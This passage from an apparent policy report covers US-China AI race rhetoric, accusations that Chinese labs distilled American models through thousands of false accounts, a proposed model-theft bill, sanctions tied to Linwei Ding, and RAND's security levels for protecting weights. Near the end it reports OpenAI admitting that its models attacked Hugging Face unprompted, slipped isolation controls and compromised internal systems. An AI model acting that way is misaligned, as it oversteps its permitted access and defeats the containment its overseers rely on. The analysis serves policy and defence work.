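Race language was common in Congress and among commentators. In April a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Rosen (2026), who attended for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* of a battle for AI superiority that "could well determine the future of global innovation". At the same hearing Chan questioned whether there was a single race to win. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

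Kratsios's accusation partly contradicts the idea that China is close to the United States in AI. He wrote that distilled models only appear to match American ones, and that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in them. If he is right, American labs are further ahead than test scores suggest. Axios nevertheless reported that the accusation pushed the rivalry into "more confrontational territory". That may also be true, because people can resent a competitor for cheating even while beating it.

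The table sorts some prominent statements by the race claims their speakers made in connection with an incident.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Are rivals close? | Is coming first decisive? | Should America go faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Monaco on Ding's indictment | Implied at most | Not stated | Not stated |
| January 2025 | Sacks on R1 | Yes | Not stated | Yes, by dropping Biden's order |
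| January 2025 | Amodei on R1 | Yes, 7 to 10 months behind | Possibly | Not stated; wants to deny China chips |
| January 2026 | Rozhavsky on Ding's verdict | Not stated | Implied by "race to dominate" | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Anthropic on distillation | Partly, thanks to copying | Not stated | Not stated; wants chip controls and joint defences |
| April 2026 | Kratsios on distillation | Less than they appear | Not stated | Not stated |
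| April 2026 | Rosen on the House hearing | Yes | Quite possibly | Not stated |

Only Sacks cited an incident as a reason for America to speed up. The others mostly wanted to protect or withhold something. A larger selection would include more people who argued as Sacks did, but the table shows that not every mention of a race is a call for speed.

The accusations may also have changed what some people think the race is about. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, concludes that the race's future depends on a contest between firms that protect their best capabilities and others that try to replicate them cheaply, which would make keeping a lead as important as extending it.

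### How China read the accusations

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of this story were in the West. He thought the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States.

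Chinese policy documents give him a good deal of support. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article that draws on a forthcoming paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use, rather than to a weapon that only the first country to build it would have. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies the article criticises for promoting the race.

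But China's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society takes a middle position, accepting that the competition is real but questioning the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. Both governments plainly want to do well in AI, but the idea that the race has a finish line seems to be mostly American.

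Chinese officials answered the accusations with phrases they already used in other trade disputes. On 9 June 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" by adding Alibaba and others to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Eight days later Lin made the same complaint about the Entity List, after Reuters reported that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The Commerce Ministry used similar language in its July reply about Kimi K3, which included a charge of hegemonic behaviour. Because officials use the same phrases for car makers, chips and chatbots, there is little sign in these replies that distillation changed their view of AI.

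Scholars quoted in state media made the argument about containment more fully. Hu Qimu of Huaqiao University told the Global Times that the two countries compete in AI and chips, but that competition "should not be equated with containment or confrontation". Hu argued that export controls have done little to slow China and tend to make its companies innovate more and rely less on American technology. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned against a "zero-sum game" and said the controls also hurt American companies and consumers. State media choose whom to quote, so the agreement between these scholars is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars in general think.

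Scholars at Fudan University offered the most detailed interpretation in May 2026, arguing that American companies and officials use distillation claims to maintain a story in which China's progress comes from American work and America's lead is irreplaceable. In their view, labs that spend billions of dollars on a model want the government to protect them from cheap competitors, and the government gains by turning a technical question into a political one. The scholars pointed out that Anthropic had used its announcement to argue for chip controls.

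The scholars are right about that, and labs do want protection from cheaper competitors. But the scholars say much more about why Americans make the accusations than about whether Chinese companies opened thousands of false accounts.

They also compare the two countries' models, reporting that developers had made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, against 27,000 from Meta's Llama. They note that DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model one day after the White House memo on distillation, and they present its popularity and low price as a rebuttal. They reject the claim that one country must dominate, but agree that China is close. They and Hu expect American restrictions to push Chinese developers to speed up their own research. Chinese commentators can therefore conclude that China should move faster without believing that coming first is decisive, because they want it to stop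 depending on a supplier that might cut it off.

American talk of an AI race may be influencing the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more generally that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. One remark at a meeting is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Accusations of theft could strengthen it by convincing Chinese officials that Washington means to hold China back whatever it does.

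### What the studies can and can't show

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the breach, Ding's case or the distillation claims on how people talk. Imbrie and colleagues' data end in 2020. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared how the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post portrayed the competition in about 3,000 news texts, but it too was published before the first incident. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed the justifications for that narrative and ways to challenge it, but did not measure its spread.

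The study closest in time is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a close reading of six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that participants, most of them from the technology industry, dismissed some forms of regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This is evidence that such arguments were familiar in the Senate before R1, but it comes from one subcommittee, and Leach did not examine hearings held afterwards.

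A before-and-after study would be fairly easy to start. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes software that finds passages presenting AI as a competition and excludes phrases such as "trade war" when they aren't about AI. Researchers could run something similar on news, speeches and hearings since 2022. They would need to separate talk of competition between countries from talk of competition between companies. They would also need to code each of the three race claims by hand, because such software wouldn't distinguish Amodei's claims from Sacks's.

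R1's effect would be the hardest to isolate, because Trump's inauguration, the end of Biden's order and the model's release all fell on one day, and the accusations of copying followed within about ten days. Ding's partial acquittal is a better test, because it removed the proven link to the Chinese government but not the finding of theft. If that link had been driving talk of a race, mentions of the case should have become less geopolitical after 20 August 2026, though researchers would have only 19 days to study before the agencies published their advisory.

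An experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of three versions of an article about a strong Chinese model, which would attribute the model to innovation, attribute it to copying or give no explanation. They would then ask readers whether China is close behind America, whether coming first is decisive and whether America should speed up. Running the experiment in both countries, with the nationalities reversed for some readers, would also show whether people react to the copying itself or to who did it.

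## What the US government did in response, and what it held back

In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of a "heist" and of "industrial-scale" campaigns, but by early December they had apparently not penalised any company for distilling an American model. Their sanctions and export restrictions were for stolen files, military links or the diversion of chips. A government panel had approved an export restriction on DeepSeek before most of the accusations, but the administration held it back to avoid friction with Beijing.

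### A memo with four commitments

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memo NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the memo's four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies who was trying to distil their models and how, help the companies coordinate against such campaigns, and work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping them. It would also "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only this last commitment concerns punishment, and it does not commit the government to imposing any penalty.

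Kratsios did not name any company in the memo (Defense One, 2026), although Anthropic had publicly named three in February. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet three weeks later, on 14 May, The Next Web reported. Kratsios may have left out the names because of the meeting, or because he was less sure of the evidence against particular companies.

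Helping the labs coordinate raises an antitrust problem because American law restricts agreements between competitors. If Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, wanted to tell a rival which payment cards a network of false accounts had used, a court would probably allow it. But Larkfield's lawyers would want to study the question first, and the network could change its cards in the meantime. The labs share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

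The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission solved a similar problem in 2014 by announcing that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing cybersecurity information. Congress put that protection into law in 2015. The Just Security author's employer has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The 2015 law was due to expire in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which supported extending it to 2035. Even if extended, the law might not cover distillation, because a paying customer who asks a chatbot questions is not obviously a threat to a computer system.

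### What the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would do

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) eight days before the memo. The bill avoids the difficult question of whether distillation is trade-secret theft by defining a separate wrong, the "model extraction attack". An attacker takes the capabilities of a closed American model without permission in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such use. A breach of contract alone could therefore expose a foreign company to sanctions.

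Officials could infer the purpose of the questions from their volume, timing and focus, from coordination among several accounts, and from how well the questions matched another model's development schedule. Anthropic described much the same clues in February. The government would not have to show that any model learned from the answers.

| Provision | What would happen | Deadline after enactment | Does it oblige the government to act? |
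|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Officials determine which foreign companies have extracted American models or sold access to false accounts, and whether governments helped | 180 days | Yes |
| Report and guidance | Congress receives the findings, with yearly updates for three years; the public receives advice on defence | 210 days | Yes |
| Public list | The government names those who carried out or directed attacks in the past year | None | Yes |
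| Entity List | A committee of officials votes on whether to list certain companies | 210 days | It must vote, but need not list anyone |
| Sanctions | The President may freeze a company's property and ban dealings with it | None | No |

The assessment could be the most useful part. An official report, with a classified annex if necessary, would apply one method to every company and would have to identify any government body that had given material help. Just Security hopes it would also show how central distillation is to each Chinese lab. The bill calls for an assessment of the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, but does not explicitly require an estimate of how much copied answers contributed to any model. It also forbids officials to publish a lab's confidential information in the list or the guidance without permission, so outsiders might see the names on the list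 but not the supporting logs.

The public list would cover only attacks from the past year. If the bill became law in December 2026 and officials took the full 180 days, that year would begin around June 2026. The list would then exclude the alleged copying for DeepSeek's R1, and probably the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

Under the Entity List provision, the committee would vote only on companies that officials identified through monitoring after the first assessment was complete. If the assessment took 180 days, only a month would remain before the deadline for the vote, and only attacks from that month would count. The committee would not have to vote on a company named in the assessment itself, though the President could still sanction it. The drafters may have wanted to give companies a chance to stop, or they may have made a mistake.

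The bill applies to any foreign company that extracts an American model, so a French lab could be listed. It does not apply to American companies, so xAI would not be listed for distilling OpenAI's models, which Elon Musk admitted it had done. Chinese critics could fairly call this a double standard. The bill's supporters could reply that American labs can sue one another at home, while a judgment against a company in Hangzhou is hard to enforce.

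### From a 43–0 vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (2026). The full House does not seem to have voted on it separately. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Members add many other measures to that bill because Congress nearly always passes it. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) made the Commerce Department responsible for the assessment and the public list, which the original bill had assigned to the State Department.

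The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It is unclear whether the House had adopted Huizenga's amendment by then. The two chambers were still reconciling their bills in October. By early December, there was no sign that H.R. 8283 had become law in any form.

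In October, members of both parties proposed a milder approach, a bill under which the government would develop guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that American companies find it "incredibly expensive" to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance would change those incentives only by making copying harder.

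### The listing of DeepSeek that never came

The main obstacle to penalties may be the administration's reluctance to impose them, rather than the vote that H.R. 8283 would require. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved in 2025 the addition of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. People familiar with the matter said the Trump administration had held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. Stan (2026) observed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that such an approval normally comes before a listing and doesn't replace it.

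The main public case against DeepSeek was that it supported China's military and intelligence operations, as a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025. The committee also approved the listing before Anthropic and the three security agencies made their accusations. So the administration was not simply excusing distillation when it left DeepSeek off the list. But if a finding that a company threatens national security was not enough to get it listed, an accusation of copying seems even less likely to be enough.

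Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened listings in July, a month after the Reuters report. Chinese companies had just learned that Washington could approve a listing and then leave it unused for months. They might have concluded that the threat was empty, or that the administration had more than 100 names ready to publish if talks went badly. China's Commerce Ministry took the threats seriously enough to demand, the same month, that the United States stop threatening sanctions.

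In November the United States listed an Alibaba unit and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, over chip diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to places or customers that the export rules forbid. The listing was not a punishment for copying, although five months earlier Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign.

### The sanctions over Linwei Ding's files

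On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, two months after a judge had thrown out his espionage convictions. One is Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the others as a Beijing investment company and three partnerships. All four belong to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

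The acquittal did not prevent this, because Congress's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), the legal authority used, does not require a link to a foreign government. The President must determine that a foreign person knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of an American's trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed, or be reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. People who gave the theft significant support can face sanctions too. Under the Act, "knowingly" also covers people who should have known.

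Under this Act, the President "determines" whether the conditions for sanctions are met, and Congress set no standard of proof for that decision. By comparison, a jury must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and officials need reasonable cause based on specific facts to add a company to the Entity List. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can sue afterwards, but American courts usually defer heavily to the government on sanctions. Once the President determines that the conditions are met, he must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties, unless he waives them in the national interest and explains why to Congress.

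Ding's remaining convictions made the finding of theft easy to defend, but the Act covers only thefts from 5 January 2023 onwards. Of the 105 documents at issue in his trial, 55 were already in his personal account by July 2022, so at most 50 can count towards the sanctions. Zhisuan did not exist as a company when the charged thefts ended in April 2023, so it is hard to see how it "engaged in" them. The State Department's finding, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), repeats the statute's words, "engaged in, or benefitted from", which cover both possibilities. Zhisuan probably did benefit, at least in raising money, since Ding promoted it by claiming it could replicate Google's technology.

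The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. It accepted Ding after the last charged upload, and prosecutors said he had deceived it with a false reference. But it knew he was offering experience with Google's internal systems, which might have made a careful investor ask what he had brought with him. Because the President may act on what someone "should have known", he can probably penalise an investor for not asking, though a prosecutor would have a much harder time convicting one.

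OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, set out the penalties in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They freeze any property the MiraclePlus partnerships have in the United States and prohibit nearly all transactions with them. They also ban large American loans, foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers and significant investment. OFAC issued a licence that gave people time to wind down existing business. Two of the partnerships are yuan funds, which presumably depend less on American banks than a dollar fund would. The President could also have put the partnerships on the Entity List, one of the twelve options, but did not.

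The State Department had chosen the same five penalties in February, when it first used the Act. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the targets were the Russian broker Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, in a case over hacking tools that Peter Williams stole. The law firm notes that the Act's Senate sponsors had made clear that China was a primary target. Even so, the government took more than three years to use the Act, and began with a Russian case.

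China's Commerce Ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'". The public evidence supports that claim in the case of Ding's files, since nobody has shown that they helped build a Chinese model, but Ding was still found to have stolen them.

Ding is appealing his theft convictions, MLex reported, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News. The sanctions do not legally depend on either appeal, because the Act does not require a conviction. But if Ding won, the government would have to defend a finding of theft that a court had rejected or sent back for retrial.

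### Would penalties stop the copying?

Just Security argues for penalties because Chinese labs gain a good deal from distillation and face few consequences for it. American labs can ban accounts, but the copiers can open new ones, so only a government can impose penalties that outweigh the gains. Just Security favours starting with the Entity List, moving to stronger sanctions if the distillation campaigns continue, and letting the President withhold penalties if they stop. It argues that this discretion gives Washington leverage that it would lose if penalties were automatic.

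FDD Action (2026), the lobbying partner of the Washington think tank FDD, adds that H.R. 8283 would close a loophole in the chip controls, because China can distil American models "instead of training its own". That overstates what distillation does, since Chinese companies that distil still train their own models. But Epoch AI estimated that distillation cuts the computing power they need severalfold, which would still weaken controls meant to keep computing power scarce.

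Z.ai, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for its military links, is a rough test of whether listing a company deters distillation. If the September advisory is right, the listing did not stop Z.ai from distilling American models. But officials had not listed it for distillation or offered to remove it if it stopped, so it had little to lose by continuing. To deter copying, a listing would need to come with such an offer, and other companies would need to believe that they could stay off the list by not copying. That is hard to believe when Washington also lists companies for military links or for diverting chips.

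A company that stopped copying might still benefit from earlier copying by others. Just Security cites an analysis by a research institute on democracy and technology, which found that other Chinese labs adopt extracted abilities through published methods and openly released models. Just Security treats this as a reason to act quickly. It is also a reason to expect less from penalties on individual companies, since labs can benefit from extraction without opening false accounts themselves.

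The restrictions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to check whether a customer was a listed lab or its affiliate, and industry groups have already complained about this. Full sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licences. A start-up that had built its product on Moonshot's free model would still have the weights on its own servers, but it might not know whether it could lawfully download the next version or pay for support. Just Security accepts these concerns and recommends exemptions and time to wind down, as OFAC allowed in October. These would reduce the disruption, but a broad exemption for free models would protect one of the main ways a distilling company gains users.

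The effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures over distillation, and it protested within a day when the State Department penalised a small start-up and its backers. It would probably respond more strongly if DeepSeek were listed. The administration evidently thought so, since it dropped or at least postponed more than 100 listings to keep relations calmer. It is not publicly known whether the administration got anything in return.

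### How far race talk drives policy

The press often set these steps in the context of a race. In a story on NSTM-4 carried by Newsday, the Associated Press said China was narrowing the gap with the United States "in the AI race". The government's accusations fit that language better than its actions do.

| Date | Step | Ground | Binding effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Z.ai goes on the Entity List | Military links | Exports need a licence |
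| 2025 | Panel approves DeepSeek and over 100 others for the list | National security; in DeepSeek's case, mainly military links | None so far |
| April 2026 | NSTM-4 and instructions to diplomats | Distillation | None |
| July 2026 | Accusation against Moonshot AI | Distillation | None |
| September 2026 | Advisory naming six companies | Distillation | None |
| October 2026 | Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus entities | Theft of Google's files | Frozen property and financial bans |
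| November 2026 | Alibaba unit and Megaspeed listed | Diversion of chips | Exports need a licence |

The reported reason for the delay in putting DeepSeek on the Entity List was relations with Beijing. The responsible committee had already agreed to the listing. Legal caution is another possible explanation, since the law on distillation is unsettled, whereas Ding's theft had gone before a jury. But officials do not need to prove a crime to put a company on the list.

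The administration left DeepSeek off the list, and in January 2026 it made it easier to apply to sell powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to China. An administration that thought everything depended on coming first in AI could be expected to accept some diplomatic friction to slow a close competitor. Trade and summit diplomacy therefore seem to have mattered more than race talk in deciding whether to impose penalties. Race talk may have had more influence on whom the government accused and on support for a bill that does not require penalties.

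The evidence for this is limited, since the reported reason for the delay comes from unnamed people. Officials who sincerely believed in the race could also have held back. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which many American industries need, so a trade fight could slow American companies as well as Chinese ones. Officials may also have been saving the listings to trade for concessions later. If the administration lists DeepSeek after a quarrel over tariffs, without publishing new evidence against it, that would strongly suggest the timing had depended on diplomacy.

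## The argument from theft to securing the labs

Penalties can only follow a theft, and the US government has rarely imposed them. Many people therefore conclude from the incidents that it is more practical to make American labs much harder to steal from. Lab security means protecting an AI company's weights, algorithmic secrets and internal systems from theft.

The argument has four premises: labs hold strategically valuable secrets, capable adversaries want them, the labs' current defences would not stop those adversaries, and better defences would stop them without unacceptable drawbacks. If all four are true, labs should improve their security, with government help if they cannot do it alone. The incidents support some of these premises much better than others. One employee and one lone hacker got past the defences of leading AI companies, but these cases are little evidence of how a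 foreign intelligence service would fare, the threat that most worries the argument's supporters.

### From one engineer's files to five security levels

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument in Situational Awareness in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He worried about the theft of a future model that could do AI research, because a thief could run many copies of it and catch up even from far behind. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good. He argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner than weights, since labs were already working on the ideas behind such a future model. He predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 with no public evidence of such a leak, but a successful theft might leave none.

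Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start by copying the security of quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Later, with government help, the labs would need isolated data centres guarded like military bases, offices built for classified work, security clearances and constant break-in tests by the National Security Agency (NSA). His main example from an AI company was Linwei Ding, who had got past Google's security, which was probably the best of any lab's.

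A few days earlier, RAND had published a common scale for discussing the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. They cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA, and arguably one at the French company Mistral, as cases in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. Neither group tells labs which level to choose.

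| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; sensitive research only for teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee | Monitoring for insider theft; controls on copying and pasting |
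| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; searches at the exits of secure rooms |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks; staff with security clearances; living quarters on site |

The consultancy Gladstone AI made the boldest version of the argument. After speaking to more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all American frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They wanted intelligence agencies to brief the labs regularly on threats, the NSA to work directly with the labs, and any national project to do its research far from cities. They neither supported nor opposed such a project, according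 to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

Harris and Harris cite Ding, link to a news story on the 2023 OpenAI breach, and mention Chinese phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. They write that Ding "siphoned" Google's secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors never showed that he passed the files to anyone. OpenAI said the phishing emails had failed.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) drew on the Gladstone report to argue for much stronger security, and described the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Marc Andreessen had used the same words in a passage that Aschenbrenner quoted in 2024. Andreessen then wrote that China was getting nightly downloads of American AI research, but called this "my own assumption". Readers who see the claim repeated may think it has more evidence behind it than it does.

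The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, but it set no security standard for labs. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan applies mainly to government rather than the private sector.

The proposals of 2026 are more concrete. The first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and hardware, because labs that want level 5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start now. In the talk *Security*, a leader of a task force of about 40 people describes a similar aim, to give American labs the option of level 5 within three years. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national "sprint" towards level 5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published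 on 30 November, argues that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies.

### What the secrets are worth and who wants them

None of the incidents shows how much a stolen secret is worth to a rival. Nobody is known to have used Ding's files, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the 2023 intruder read. The argument that stolen secrets have strategic value therefore depends on estimates. Researchers at the labs told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

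Harris and Harris give DeepSeek's V3 as an example, crediting three simple techniques with cutting the computing power it needed more than tenfold. Dario Amodei thought V3 was roughly on the normal trend for falling costs, so that figure may be too high. The example also shows a limit to the value of American secrets, because DeepSeek developed the techniques itself and then published them. A secret gives an advantage only until a rival works it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this can take weeks or years.

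The value of weights is easier to demonstrate. Anyone who stole the weights of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could run those models without OpenAI's safeguards and use them for hacking.

There is decent evidence that people in China want what American labs have. The phishing emails suggest that a China-based group tried to get into OpenAI, and six Chinese developers allegedly went to great trouble to collect American models' answers. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had offered senior jobs to nearly everyone behind a Google paper. Hiring them would be ordinary recruitment, but it would also bring in what they knew. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China, though outsiders can't check that account.

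Harris and Harris heard from lab insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and they think Americans should assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. They rely on confidential interviews, a former defence official's judgement and how easy the theft appears to be. These are good reasons for suspicion, but the public evidence does not justify saying that China has "almost certainly" succeeded already.

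The distillation campaigns are some evidence against the claim about weights, because they suggest that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did not have Claude's. A company with the weights could produce as many answers as it liked on its own computers, including the reasoning that Anthropic hides, and would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts and keep replacing them after bans. However, Chinese intelligence might have stolen the weights without sharing them, or the companies might have had the weights but preferred to use Anthropic's chips because they were short of their own.

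### How well the labs defend themselves

The best evidence on current defences appeared in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put the companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. At that level, a lab can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The reviewers' reports are not public, and the ratings concern model weights, which are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets.

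In a December post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) cites a July break-in at OpenAI in which the security start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts. This seems to be the test that the press reported in September. If a start-up could do that, an intelligence service presumably could too, although no reports say that Hacktron reached any model weights.

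Labs have improved their security since 2023. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company started investing in security years before ChatGPT, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), another reprint of the New York Times article on the breach, published in The Star. OpenAI had also put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Harris and Harris's sources agreed that security had improved somewhat, but thought it still completely inadequate against states.

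One of those sources, a former OpenAI researcher, described two flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said staff had reported both, but management did nothing about them for months. His account is detailed, but it comes from one unnamed person, and he did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaws.

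OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, supports the view that defences are still weak. The company admits that its models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, got around controls meant to isolate them, and compromised parts of its internal research systems. It asks governments to require all frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't may fall behind, so a rule for everyone would suit OpenAI. In Harris and Harris's report, another former employee guessed that OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger but expected no punishment for bad security and feared losing the race to AGI if they improved it.

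### Which measures would have stopped the known cases

Level 3 measures would probably have stopped Ding's copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend clipboard controls, which could have blocked the pasting that got his files past Google's monitoring. They also recommend software that learns how employees normally behave and flags unusual activity, which should have caught his year of uploads to a personal cloud account. Finally, they recommend compartments that limit each employee to the secrets needed for their work, whereas more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents Ding took.

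A determined insider could get around some of this. Prosecutors say that after Google caught Samaneh Ghandali transferring files, she and her husband photographed screens instead. Laptop software can't prevent that, so labs would have to ban phones from sensitive rooms, a level 4 measure. Even then, employees could still remember what they had read.

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is harder to assess because nobody has said how the intruder got in. But OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual, and level 2 is supposed to stop most individual professional hackers not making a major effort. If OpenAI was right, either its staff forum fell short of level 2 or the intruder was unusually skilled, persistent or lucky. Compartments would have limited the damage, since a stolen login would have opened one team's discussions instead of a company-wide forum.

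Guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which doesn't require access to them. RAND's researchers list distillation among the ways to imitate a model, but leave the misuse of ordinary customer access largely outside their study. One of their level 3 measures, a limit on the number of questions per login, would have had little effect on the campaigns Anthropic described, because the 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Even a lab that protected its weights at level 5 would have to send answers to customers, and a distiller could collect them. Checking customers' identities, linking accounts that work together and warning other labs about them would help more.

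| Case | What would probably have helped | Would guarding the weights have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Clipboard controls, monitoring of unusual uploads, compartments | No, he took no weights |
| 2023 intruder at OpenAI | Basic protection of the forum, compartments | No, the intruder took messages |
| Alleged distillers | Identity checks, detection of linked accounts, sharing between labs | No, they used the models' answers |

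The three best-known incidents are therefore poor arguments for guarding weights, although much of the work on lab security aims to protect them. The leak of LLaMA and the damage that a stolen model could do in future are better arguments.

Some protections, such as limits on how fast data can leave a system, work much better for weights than for ideas. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, has a three-terabyte model and lets only one megabyte a second leave the system that stores it. A thief would need about five weeks to copy the model, which gives Larkfield time to notice. A 100-kilobyte description of how Larkfield trained the model would get out in a tenth of a second. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

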